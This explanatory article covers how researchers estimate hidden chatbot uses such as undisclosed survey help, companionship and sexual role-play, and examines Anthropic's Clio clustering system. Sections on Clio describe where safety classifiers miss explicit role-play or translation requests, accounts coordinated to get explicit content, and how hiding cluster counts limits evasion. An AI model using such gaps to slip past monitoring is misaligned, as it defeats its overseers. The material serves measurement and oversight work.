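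The researchers had also recorded copying and pasting, with the participants' consent. They flagged anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted text for every open-ended question. These rules flagged four of the 50 people who took the standard survey, one of the 50 who took a longer version, and none of the 50 the researchers had asked to avoid AI. All five denied using a language model. Pasting doesn't prove that they used one, because some people draft their answers in another program. The rules also miss anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer.

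The lack of admissions is fairly weak evidence of lying. If 1% of participants used AI, the rate Sehgal and colleagues found across submissions, a group of 150 would contain one or two users on average and would have a 22% chance of containing none. The result does suggest that at most about 2% of similar participants would admit to using AI.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online work, 38.8% of the 49 people who took the standard survey said they had used AI. Xu and Malkin suspect some of them clicked at random, and about 41% had closely related internet addresses, which may point to coordinated accounts. When many respondents are careless, their reports of using AI may be no more reliable than their denials.

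### Data donation and the right of access

Donors in Europe can obtain their files through the GDPR's right of access or its right to take personal data elsewhere. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, point out that these files can cover years of private behavior and that researchers can link them to other information about the same person. They also warn that companies design the files for users, not for research. The contents differ between services and can change from year to year, so a missing record does not always mean that nothing happened.

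Karnam and colleagues used the GDPR's right of access to build InVivoGPT, a collection of 300 donated ChatGPT histories. It contains about 138,000 conversations and 826,000 turns, each a user's message and the reply. Half the donors lived in the United States, where residents generally don't have this right under the GDPR, so the method also depended on OpenAI offering downloads there. The researchers labelled the conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, so that no company other than OpenAI, which already held them, would see them. Role-play made up 6.4% of the conversations and mental health 5.7%.

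InVivoGPT has the same problem with "ever" as the Prolific study. The share of donors who treated ChatGPT as a companion in at least one turn a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Over the same period, companion turns rose only from 5.7% to 9.1% of the average donor's turns. In a validation sample, the model labelled the relationship correctly 72% of the time. If it wrongly labelled 1% of turns as companionship, a donor with 117 turns a month, about the average, would have a 69% chance of at least one false companion turn in a month. The rise in the share of turns is therefore better evidence of growing companionship than the rise in the share of donors.

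The legal right behind these studies may become narrower. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes the European Commission proposed in November 2025, could restrict access requests made for purposes other than data protection. Turki's example is a worker gathering evidence for an employment dispute, but a company might also object to a request made to donate data to researchers. The change is not yet law. EU governments agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), but talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until it has settled its own.

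### Who agrees to donate

Many people who say they would donate their data never do. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing to donate, but only about a third of those did. That is roughly 27% of everyone asked, about the same as the share of qualifying Prolific workers who donated their ChatGPT history.

Agreement can be much higher when donating takes little effort. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026), a Swiss experiment, 91.7% of participants agreed to donate their conversations with a political chatbot. The researchers stored nothing, but participants did not know this. Offering people more control over their data did not significantly raise the share who agreed, but those who had that control often limited the data to academic use and chose a date for its deletion. People are probably also more willing to hand over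 political conversations from an experiment than years of private chats.

For a hidden use, the main risk is that the use itself affects who donates. People with sexual role-play in their history may refuse, which would make the estimate too low. Selection can also work in the other direction. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, people with lower well-being were more likely to donate their Character.AI chats. Adjusting for age and gender does not remove this bias, because people of the same age and gender can differ in what they have to hide.

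Sehgal and colleagues could check for selection at one stage. The 425 people who uploaded their Prolific records sent ChatGPT a median of 1.18 messages a day, the same as the 342 who donated a chat history but did not upload their records. This makes it less likely that heavy ChatGPT users avoided uploading their records, although the two groups could still differ in how often they used ChatGPT on paid studies. The comparison also leaves out the 2,117 people who qualified for the first study but never donated a chat history.

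*How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 10,536 messages, but they came from only 36 undergraduates. Even if none of the 36 histories showed a particular use, up to about 8% of similar students could still use ChatGPT that way.

### Other people's details and missing services

Donors can consent to sharing their own private information, but their chats also contain information about people who never agreed to take part in research. Karnam and colleagues found information about family or friends in 12.8% of turns. If a donor described a sister's illness to ChatGPT, for example, she may be recognizable even after researchers remove her name.

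Some donation tools limit this exposure by processing the file on the donor's device. One tool that Zhao and colleagues describe, Dona, removes the text of private messages and sends researchers only details such as their times and lengths. Researchers can use these details to study how evenly two people contribute to a conversation, but not to tell whether ChatGPT answered a survey question. A study like the one on Prolific could still collect much less text by checking message times first. More than 98% of submissions in that study had no overlapping chat, which message times alone would be enough to establish, so only messages from around the remaining submissions would need to leave the donor's device.

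Of the 408 Prolific donors, 76.5% used another chatbot more than once a month, and the researchers had no record of those conversations. The missing conversations make the estimates too low. Selecting weekly ChatGPT users probably makes them too high for Prolific as a whole, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

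## Companionship and sexual role-play: why the estimates differ so widely

Some services are mainly for chatting with invented characters, and a study of ChatGPT histories misses them. On Character.AI, for example, people chat with romantic partners, fictional heroes, mentors and therapists created by other users. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; a revised version of *The Rise of AI Companions*) surveyed 1,131 adult Character.AI users in the United States and collected chat histories from 237 of them. Depending on the measure, 11.8%, 51.0% or 92.9% of participants used chatbots for companionship.

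The researchers recruited through Prolific and accepted only people who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters. These were committed users of a service built for role-play, so none of the three percentages applies to chatbot users in general.

### Three measures of companionship

The 11.8% comes from a multiple-choice question about people's primary use of character chatbots. They could pick only one of productivity, entertainment, curiosity, social or relational use, and "other". The researchers counted the social option as companionship. Someone who mostly plays adventure games with the characters and occasionally confides in one would truthfully pick entertainment. The social option may also have put people off by describing chatbots as "a personal, human-like means of interaction with social value".

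To get the 51.0% figure, the researchers asked everyone to describe their relationship with character chatbots in a few keywords, then used GPT-4o to sort the answers. An answer such as "friend and tool" counted as both companionship and productivity. Some people may have repeated the sample keywords in the question (friend, system, partner and tool), two of which suggest companionship. Of those who had not picked companionship as their primary use, 46.8% still used companionship terms. The published percentages also imply that nearly one in five of those who had picked it used no such term.

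The 92.9% is the share of donors with at least one companionship-like session in their chat history. A language model on the researchers' own server summarized each of the 4,664 sessions, and GPT-4o classified the summaries. Romantic role-play appeared in 68.0% of the sessions, and emotional or social support in 80.3%. The share of donors could be about as high even if companionship were a small part of most people's use. Donors averaged about 20 sessions each, and if every session had a one-in-eight chance of being companionship-like, a donor with 20 sessions would have a 93% chance of at least one.

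A single user can fit all three results. Suppose a woman has 17 sessions of fantasy adventure, two of romance and one about a bad day at work. She picks entertainment as her primary use, describes her favorite character as a "friend", and has at least one companionship-like session. Her answers are all honest, and an average of the three measures would be meaningless.

The 92.9% also conflicts with another number in the paper. Zhang and colleagues report that 47.8% of the donors who did not pick companionship as their primary use had at least one companionship-like session. If about 12% of donors picked companionship, as in the full sample, the overall share could be at most about 54%. Other results fit the higher figure better. Among donors who mainly wanted entertainment, about 80% had sessions with emotional support and 79% had sessions with romance. Most donors seem to have had some companionship-like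 conversation, but the exact share is uncertain.

Labelling errors probably explain little of the gap between the measures. Three people checked samples of the software's work and agreed with 92% of its keyword descriptions and 93% of its session classifications.

### Who donated their chats

About one in five survey respondents donated a chat history, for which the researchers paid $20. Donors were more open with chatbots than other respondents, so their chats are probably more intimate than average. However, people who picked companionship as their primary use were about as likely to donate as everyone else. Donors also chose which conversations to share and could remove sensitive passages first, so the most embarrassing material may be missing.

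To adjust for who donated, the researchers used a Heckman selection model, which estimates two equations together. One predicts who donates. The other predicts an outcome, such as well-being, among the donors. Unmeasured traits, such as loneliness, can affect both and bias the results. The model represents this bias as an extra term:

average outcome among donors = xβ + ρσλ

xβ is the outcome the model would predict for similar people if donation were unrelated to the outcome. ρ is the correlation between the unmeasured influences on donating and the unmeasured influences on the outcome, and σ is the spread of the latter. λ is larger for people whose measured traits made them unlikely to donate. If ρ is zero, there is no bias. Otherwise, the model estimates the extra term and separates it from the relationships of interest.

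This correction works best when some variable affects donation but not the outcome, such as a payment that researchers vary at random. Zhang and colleagues predicted donation from age, gender, relationship status and length of use, but all four also appear in their well-being equation. The correction therefore relies heavily on an assumption about how the unmeasured traits are distributed. The donation equation also omits self-disclosure and intensity of use, although both predicted donation in the researchers' comparison. The researchers applied the correction only to their statistical models, so the 92.9% is an unadjusted share of the donors.

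### Does fiction count?

Much of what people do on Character.AI is fiction, and a short summary of a session may not show whether a user is confiding or playing a part. In one of the paper's examples of emotional support, a user asks for the strength to carry on a legacy and handle a role in an ongoing conflict, which sounds like a character in a story. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that romantic or sexual scenes may serve a narrative rather than an ongoing relationship.

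Whether fictional romantic scenes should count depends on the purpose of the study. A safety team concerned about emotional dependence needs to know whether users rely on a character, and one evening spent role-playing a vampire romance is weak evidence of that. A team concerned about sexual content should count the same evening, because the user sees the same words whether or not they are part of a story. Companionship and sexual role-play overlap, so a study should report each separately, along with the overlap.

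The researchers analyzed the topics of each session separately, so they could not distinguish someone who tried 20 different romances from someone who returned to the same partner 20 times, even though the second pattern looks much more like companionship.

### Emotional conversations with Claude and ChatGPT

Companionship looks rare in Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). The company analyzed about 4.5 million conversations from Free and Pro accounts using Clio, software that groups and counts conversations without researchers reading them. It classified 131,484 conversations (2.9%) as affective, meaning personal exchanges in which the user had an emotional or psychological need. Most of these involved coaching or advice about relationships with other people. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and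 romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%.

Some of the difference from Character.AI comes from what Anthropic counted. Anthropic first removed conversations that focused on creating content, including stories and fictional dialogue, because it considered Claude a tool in those cases. It also dropped role-plays with fewer than four messages from the user. If Claude refused a sexual role-play and the user gave up after two messages, the attempt would not count.

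Anthropic also trains Claude to steer away from romantic role-play and bans sexually explicit content. The figure of under 0.1% therefore measures how often such role-play happens despite these restrictions, and users may want it much more often.

Anthropic did not analyze individual users, so the study can't show whether many people occasionally seek companionship from Claude or a few do so constantly. The study found that long coaching or counseling conversations sometimes turned into companionship, which a survey question about why people open the app would miss.

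OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), which relied on automated classifiers, also found low shares. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%. The 1.9% is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 2.9%, because one is a share of messages and the other a share of conversations. Neither of OpenAI's categories measures companionship, since the first could include a question about how to apologize to a sister and the second a text adventure about dragons.

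### Asking people about companionship

Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% of US adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. About half of adults use chatbots, so the shares among users are roughly 8% and 20%. In the same survey, one in five adults under 30 said they got emotional support from chatbots (Pew, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

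A broader question gives a much larger number. In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of US adults who use the internet reported significant emotional or social use of AI. The two surveys were within about seven months of each other, so the wording probably explains more of the difference than any real growth does.

Several surveys have found that about a third of young people use AI as a companion. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports a similar share in an 11-country survey by Young Life, a Christian youth organization. Most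 of those with a companion said it was easier to confide in the AI than in some friends or relatives.

The figures for US teenagers are lower. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports on a Pew survey in which 12% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Location may explain part of the gap. In the Gallup survey, young people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom were the least interested in AI, and only 20% used it daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil.

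The word "companion" also covers very different attachments. Gault describes the same 33% both as people who "had an AI companion" and as people who had used AI as one. Someone who chatted with a bot once might agree with the second description but not the first. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

Some headline figures combine uses that need separate counts. Chatterjee (2026), in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, reports that four in five teens use chatbots for those two purposes. Schoolwork could account for nearly all of those teens, so the figure does not show how many seek emotional support.

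Stigma may lower all of these survey estimates. Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users whether they were proud to tell people they used character chatbots. Answers averaged 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 7 and varied widely, so many users were not proud of it. Some of them might not report using AI for companionship in a survey of the general public.

### Role-play on open-weight models

Role-play looks far more common in *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which studied OpenRouter, a service that lets people and apps send requests to hundreds of models from many companies. Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens, or word fragments, processed by open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. These models often have looser content filters than commercial ones.

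Measuring use by share of tokens gives long conversations extra weight. Apps usually resend the whole conversation with every new message, so a role-play of 100 exchanges at 300 tokens each would use about 1.5 million tokens, as many as 5,000 separate questions of the same length. But programming requests often contain more than 20,000 tokens of input, so role-play could still be a larger share of requests than of tokens. Neither share measures how many people role-play, especially since one account may belong to an app with thousands of users.

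The role-play category is also broad. It includes role-playing games, creative dialogue and everything that Google's text classifier tagged as adult, whether or not anyone was playing a role. Adult content made up 15.4% of role-play tokens across all models. The classifier read only the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, so it would probably miss a scene that became sexual only after that point.

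OpenRouter classified about 0.25% of prompts, all from customers who had opted in for a discount. Customers who wanted to keep their use private could pay full price and stay out of the sample. But hobbyists who role-play for hours have more reason than most to want the discount.

Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports that open-weight models have since grown from about a third of OpenRouter's tokens to 69.1%. It gives no figure for role-play, and it would be a mistake to apply the old 52% to the new total. Even in 2025, role-play made up only about 33% of tokens on Chinese open-weight models, less than programming and technology combined.

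| Source | Date | Platform | Unit | Definition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | Character.AI | Survey respondents | Companionship is the primary use | 11.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | Character.AI | Survey respondents | Describes chatbots in companionship terms | 51.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | Character.AI | Chat donors | At least one companionship-like session | 92.9% |
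| Anthropic | June 2025 | Claude, Free and Pro | Conversations | Affective | 2.9% |
| Anthropic | June 2025 | Claude, Free and Pro | Conversations | Companionship or role-play | Under 0.5% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | ChatGPT, consumer accounts | Messages | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | ChatGPT, consumer accounts | Messages | Games and role-play | 0.4% |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | December 2025 | Open-weight models on OpenRouter | Tokens | Role-play, including all adult content | About 52% |
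| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Any chatbot | US adults | Uses chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Silberling, on a Pew survey | February 2026 | Any chatbot | US teens | Uses chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Elon University | September 2026 | Any AI | US adults online | Significant emotional or social use | 27% |
| Crossmap News, on Young Life's survey | September 2026 | Any AI | Young people in 11 countries | Has an AI companion | Over a third |
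| Gault, on Gallup's survey | November 2026 | Any AI | People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Has used AI as a companion | 33% |

### What a provider's data leave out

A provider can count only the conversations on its own service, and people who want sexual role-play have good reason to use other services. Suppose a general assistant hosts 95% of all conversations and 0.1% of those are romantic role-play, while a companion app hosts the other 5% and 68% of those are romantic role-play. Romantic role-play would then make up about 3.5% of all conversations, 35 times the share that the assistant's provider would report. The market shares are invented, but a small companion app could account for more of the total than a very large assistant.

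When people run models on their own computers, no provider has a record of the conversations. Aubakirova and colleagues note that people are especially likely to run small models this way, so OpenRouter's figures miss much of the use of these models. Someone who wants complete privacy for sexual role-play has a reason to run a model locally. Surveys can reach these users, and so can data donation if the software saves a history, but aggregate conversation analysis cannot.

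OpenAI's study also left out deleted conversations and users who had opted out of having their chats train its models. People are probably more likely to delete embarrassing chats than other chats, which would make the estimate for a hidden use too low. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures both exclude business accounts. Including them would probably lower the share of companionship, since people mostly use those accounts for work, but it might reveal that some employees also use them to confide in a chatbot.

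### Do users hold back or leave?

Users who learn that someone may read their chats can avoid sensitive subjects or take them to another service. People have reacted this way to surveillance before. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found a sudden drop in views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles after the June 2013 news reports about US government surveillance.

It is easier to show that people worry about chatbot privacy than that the worry changes their behavior. The Next Web (2026) reports that 71% of respondents in Pew's research expected AI to make personal data less secure. Many people confide in chatbots anyway. In the Character.AI histories, 18.0% of the conversations with high self-disclosure involved suicidal thoughts and 17.5% involved substance use. But these users had agreed to let researchers see their chats, so they were probably less guarded than most.

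On OpenRouter, commercial models' share of role-play tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to about 42% late that year. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that looser filters attract users to open-weight models. Privacy is a less convincing explanation, because a request sent through OpenRouter still goes to a company's server.

A court order created a better opportunity to test for self-censorship. In May 2025, a US judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI could compare how often sensitive subjects came up before and after news of the order spread. Researchers would also need a survey or donated histories from several services to tell whether any drop meant that people had stopped discussing those subjects or had moved to another app.

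### Leaked and shared chats

Researchers can also study conversations that have become public, but the people in them consented to very different things. WildChat's users knew that their chats would be published. Someone who creates a link to a ChatGPT conversation may only want to show it to a friend, and someone whose chats leak has not agreed to share them at all.

In 2025 the Washington Post analyzed about 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through public links. People discussed their emotions in about 10% of them. That is about five times the share OpenAI reported for relationships and personal reflection, although the Post counted conversations and OpenAI counted messages. Selection probably matters too, because people share chats they find useful, funny or moving, and few would create a link to their own sexual role-play. The collection could therefore overstate emotional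 conversations and understate sexual ones.

Leaks can expose uses that people wouldn't disclose. In 2025, the security company UpGuard found poorly secured servers that were leaking prompts sent to open-weight models. It collected about 950 messages containing 108 role-play scenarios, five of which involved children. This is good evidence that such use exists outside the large providers' services and safeguards. It can't show how common such use is, because the sample depended on which operators had made a security mistake, and a few heavy users could have written most of the messages.

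These datasets compromise the privacy of the people in them. The shared ChatGPT conversations contained hundreds of email addresses, and other details in a chat can identify its writer. ChatGPT once let users make shared chats visible to search engines. OpenAI removed the option in 2025 after private conversations appeared in search results, but this could not erase copies others had already saved.

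Researchers who use leaked chats can reduce the harm by keeping the text on a secure machine and publishing only counts. Zhang and colleagues had a model paraphrase every example they published, even though their donors had consented, and many leak studies would find it hard to justify skipping that step. Paraphrasing still requires someone to hold the original chats, and people who don't know their conversations have leaked can't ask for them to be deleted.

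## Anthropic's Clio: clustering conversations that no researcher reads

An AI company already stores its users' conversations, so it doesn't need leaked or donated chats. But having staff read enough conversations to measure hidden uses would be slow, invasive for users and sometimes distressing for the readers. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic tried to avoid this by having Claude models read the conversations and showing researchers only cluster descriptions and counts. The low estimates of companionship on Claude came from the Clio system, which Anthropic (2026) now calls Anthropic Insights.

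### From a conversation to a cluster

Suppose Marta, who works in a bakery in a small town, tells Claude that she has lost $14,000 on betting apps. Her husband doesn't know, and she wants advice on how to tell him.

Clio begins with a random sample of conversations, and the sampling method affects the counts. For a study of general use, Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations directly, so long and short ones had the same chance of selection. For a comparison of languages, it sampled Claude's replies and then kept one per conversation. The second method makes a conversation with 20 replies up to 20 times as likely to be sampled as a conversation with one reply, so long role-plays would look more common than they are.

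A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each sampled conversation and answers one or more facet questions, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" It is instructed to write at most two sentences and leave out names, locations and other proper nouns, but not to avoid harmful or sensitive subjects. For Marta, it might write that the user wants help telling a spouse about hidden gambling losses. The summary omits her name, the bakery and the town but keeps the hidden gambling, because without it the summary would be useless for measuring that subject. Other facets can record the conversation's language or rate how concerning it is, and ordinary software can count the messages.

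Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in Clio) that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so Marta's summary should be close to one about confessing a secret credit card debt, even if the two share few words.

K-means, a standard clustering method, then sorts the embeddings into k clusters, where the researchers choose k. It starts with k provisional centers and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average of its embeddings, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. Each round reduces, or at least does not increase, the total

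Σ ‖x<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>c(i)</sub>‖²

where x<sub>i</sub> is an embedding and μ<sub>c(i)</sub> is the center of its cluster. Suppose each embedding were a single number, the values were 1, 2, 9 and 10, and k were 2. With starting centers at 1 and 2, the first cluster would contain only 1, and the second would contain 2, 9 and 10. The centers would move to 1 and 7. The value 2 would now be closer to the first center, so it would switch clusters. The centers would move to 1.5 and 9.5, and nothing would change after that.

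K-means places every conversation in a cluster, even if it resembles no others. If few people wrote about hidden gambling, Marta's summary might join a cluster about household debt or about confessing an affair. Anthropic uses thousands of clusters for large samples but keeps the exact number secret, because people running many accounts could use it to work out how much activity would escape notice.

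Clio next drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The account minimum is needed because one person could have 100 conversations about the same secret. If Marta's cluster contained only four people, no researcher would see it.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names and describes each remaining cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, so that it can identify what sets the cluster apart. It does not receive the conversations. Marta's cluster might get the name "Plan how to tell a partner about hidden debts".

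Finally, the same model rates the privacy of each cluster's name and description from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that the text could identify a person, 2 that it could identify a specific organization or community, and 3 that it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people. Clio removes clusters that score 1 or 2. The audit instructions' examples of a 5, the most private score, include descriptions of a user's severe suicidal thoughts and of sexually explicit role-play. The audit therefore checks whether a description could identify someone, not whether its subject is sensitive, and Marta's cluster would pass.

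Claude also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, in which Marta's cluster might sit under a broad heading such as personal advice. Someone who looked only at the top level would not learn that people discuss hidden gambling. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analyzing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

### Why Clio has no formal guarantee

Tamkin and colleagues considered two formal approaches, differential privacy and k-anonymity. K-anonymity requires each person's released record to be indistinguishable from those of at least k − 1 others. Both approaches are difficult to apply to free-text descriptions. Researchers can hide one person's effect on a count by adding random noise, but adding noise to a sentence is less simple.

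Clio combines four safeguards: privacy instructions for the summaries, minimum cluster sizes, privacy instructions for the cluster descriptions, and a final audit. Anthropic's researchers also ran the auditor on each stage's output for a sample of 5,000 conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions, all of which scored at least 4.

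The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the leak rate is zero. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, as in the paper's cost estimate, 5,000 conversations would produce about 50 clusters. Finding no leaks in 50 clusters is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. (An appendix lists 25,000 conversations for this test, which would lower the limit to about 1.2%.)

The test also depends on the auditor detecting private information. The researchers checked this with 1,237 cluster descriptions, about half of which contained fictional private details they had added with the help of models. The auditor classified 98% correctly. Added names and addresses may be easier to detect than a combination of facts that identifies one person, such as an unusual job and a rare illness.

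Several safeguards are safer than one only if they don't all fail on the same text. If two safeguards each miss 15% of private details independently, about 2% get past both. But Claude models write the summaries, describe the clusters and audit the results, so they may miss the same details. If none recognizes a local nickname as identifying, for example, adding another may not help. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures could be correlated in this way.

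*Urania* (2025) proposes a formally private alternative to Clio and points out that Clio's exact guarantee is hard to state because it depends on how the language model behaves. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz extracted medical details from synthetic chats that they had run through a local copy of Clio.

### How accurate are the clusters?

Researchers who can't read the conversations need another reason to trust the clusters. Tamkin and colleagues tested the clustering on invented chats, for which they knew the right answers, and had people check samples of real chats.

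| Test | Ordinary material | Concerning material |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic chats assigned to the right category | 94% of 19,476 | 84% of 19,488 |
| Conversation summaries that reviewers judged accurate | 93% of 100 | 98% of 100 |
| Cluster titles that reviewers judged accurate | 99% of 100 | 96% of 83 |

For the synthetic test, the researchers chose 20 ordinary categories, such as financial planning, and 18 concerning ones, such as dangerous do-it-yourself medical procedures. Claude generated narrower topics within each, then wrote conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio clustered the conversations without access to the categories, and Claude then matched each cluster to a category. Random guessing among the 20 ordinary categories would have been right 5% of the time.

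Accuracy on the ordinary chats ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. The published breakdown by language doesn't cover the concerning chats, so it can't show whether Clio recognizes a hidden use equally well in every language.

The lower accuracy on concerning chats matters more for measuring hidden uses. Tamkin and colleagues attribute it partly to Claude's tendency to avoid such material, which may have worsened both the synthetic chats and the sorting. Some categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices. Real conversations could be even harder to sort, because people may use slang or hints for things they are ashamed of, while Claude wrote the test chats to fit a known topic.

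Even with 94% accuracy, Clio could count a rare use poorly. Suppose the 6% of misplaced conversations were spread evenly over the 19 wrong categories. Each category would then wrongly receive about 0.3% of the conversations that belong elsewhere. If a hidden use made up 0.1% of all conversations, Clio's estimate would be about 0.4%, and about three quarters of the conversations counted would be false positives.

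Real clusters seem to contain fewer false positives than this. Reviewers checked 5,904 assignments and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. But this check can't measure how many conversations about the same subject ended up in other clusters. Marta's conversation could reasonably go under gambling, debt or marriage, and an analyst who counted only the gambling cluster might miss it.

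Researchers can use Clio without reading anyone's chats, but Anthropic needed people to read 200 real conversations to check Clio's summaries. Half of the conversations were random, and safety software had flagged the rest.

The summaries were worst for long conversations about several subjects. Claude sometimes left out some of the user's requests, but usually kept the most harmful ones. The summaries could therefore miss some hidden uses more often than others. If a user spends an hour on a spreadsheet and then asks for an explicit scene, the summary will probably include the request, but it may leave out a passing mention of loneliness. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) also cautions that the accuracy figures apply to questions about topics, not to judgments about users' emotions.

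### What Clio found about forbidden use

Clio revealed a large group of accounts that used the same complex prompt to generate sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic's investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation of its ban on explicit content, so the coordination was the reason for removal. Clio also exposed accounts that resold access to Claude and a network that generated keywords to raise websites in search results. No single conversation in the keyword network broke the rules, and only the pattern across accounts revealed the network.

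Such cases could also distort counts of hidden uses. One operator with 200 automated accounts could make sexual role-play look much more common than it is among ordinary users. Clio's minimum number of accounts would not prevent this, because it counts accounts rather than people.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that flag conversations for possible violations. They clustered 500,000 conversations and had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5. They compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so one measure accounted for about half of the variation in the other.

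The classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster about unconstrained fictional role-play with sensitive themes, and 60% in one about uncensored novels with extreme sex and violence. They also often missed requests to translate explicit material. A team that measured forbidden role-play by counting flags would therefore probably undercount it.

The classifiers did not necessarily miss 69% of violations in the role-play cluster. A cluster's title describes its general theme, and some of the conversations may have broken no rule. Claude may also have refused some requests. The researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct because they correlated at 0.84 with human ratings of the 200 conversations. That correlation shows that Claude and the reviewers ranked conversations similarly, but they may still have disagreed about which ones broke a rule.

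Other clusters contained mostly harmless conversations that the classifiers had flagged. These conversations included requests for résumé help, questions about computer security, advice on choosing a profile picture, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy role-playing game. Résumés may have triggered the classifiers because they contain a lot of personal information, as do forbidden attempts to track people.

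Wrongly flagging a conversation can reduce the user's privacy. Anthropic's privacy policy that took effect in July 2026 allows the company to use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its models, even if the user has opted out of model training, according to the text reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to company policies. A job seeker who has opted out could lose that protection for a conversation if a classifier wrongly flags their résumé.

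### Safety runs have fewer protections

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it turns off some of the safeguards that protect users in research. It needs to find the accounts that break the rules, and a minimum cluster size could hide a dangerous use by a few people.

| | Research runs | Safety runs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cluster sizes | Yes | No |
| Audit of cluster descriptions | Yes | No |
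| Results lead back to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who can see the results | Researchers, and the public if Anthropic publishes them | A small number of authorized staff |

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which announced the system, gives "incite hateful behavior" as an example of a cluster title that could lead staff to review individual accounts. A few authorized employees can then read conversations flagged for violating the rules. Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on a cluster, so reviewers can notice when a suspicious cluster is harmless.

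Before the 2024 US elections, a model selected conversations about politics or voting, and Clio clustered them. Staff examined the suspicious clusters, sometimes read conversations, and removed some accounts. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning that Anthropic's rules forbid, such as writing campaign material. Anthropic also ran Clio in October 2024, after launching a feature that let Claude operate a computer, to look for harms it had not predicted.

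Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells users that research runs give employees no access to raw conversations and never analyze a specific person's behavior. Its last paragraph adds that Anthropic uses "a different version of Clio" for safety and that staff can link those results to accounts. Both statements can be true, but a user who remembers only the first might believe that nobody at Anthropic can connect a cluster to them.

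How well the research safeguards protect users depends on what they have to hide. Marta broke no rule and mainly wants to keep her husband and neighbors from finding out. The safeguards help her because a published cluster would not name her or her town. Someone who uses Claude for forbidden sexual role-play may be more worried about losing the account, and the research safeguards don't prevent a separate safety run from finding the role-play.

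People in a crisis may fall between these two cases. Claude rates how concerning a conversation is on a scale that lists possible self-harm as an example of a 4, meaning "very concerning" and likely to need review. Someone who confides suicidal thoughts could therefore receive a higher score than someone who breaks a minor rule. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that anyone will read the conversation, but the person might reasonably want to know that someone could.

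Anthropic says it gives its Safeguards team the aggregated results when a research run reveals a violation of its rules. Those results don't identify accounts, but the team could use them to decide what to look for in a safety run. The privacy of a research run therefore depends on Anthropic's policies and access controls as well as on the software.

### Limits on what Clio can show

Clio can identify what users ask for, but often not why. One of the WildChat conversations in the paper's appendix consists of a multiple-choice question about the American colonists, followed by "(1 Point)". The label suggests that the user copied the question from a graded quiz. Clio's summary omits the label, and Clio groups the conversation with others about answering or creating questions on history and politics, which could include requests from teachers writing tests.

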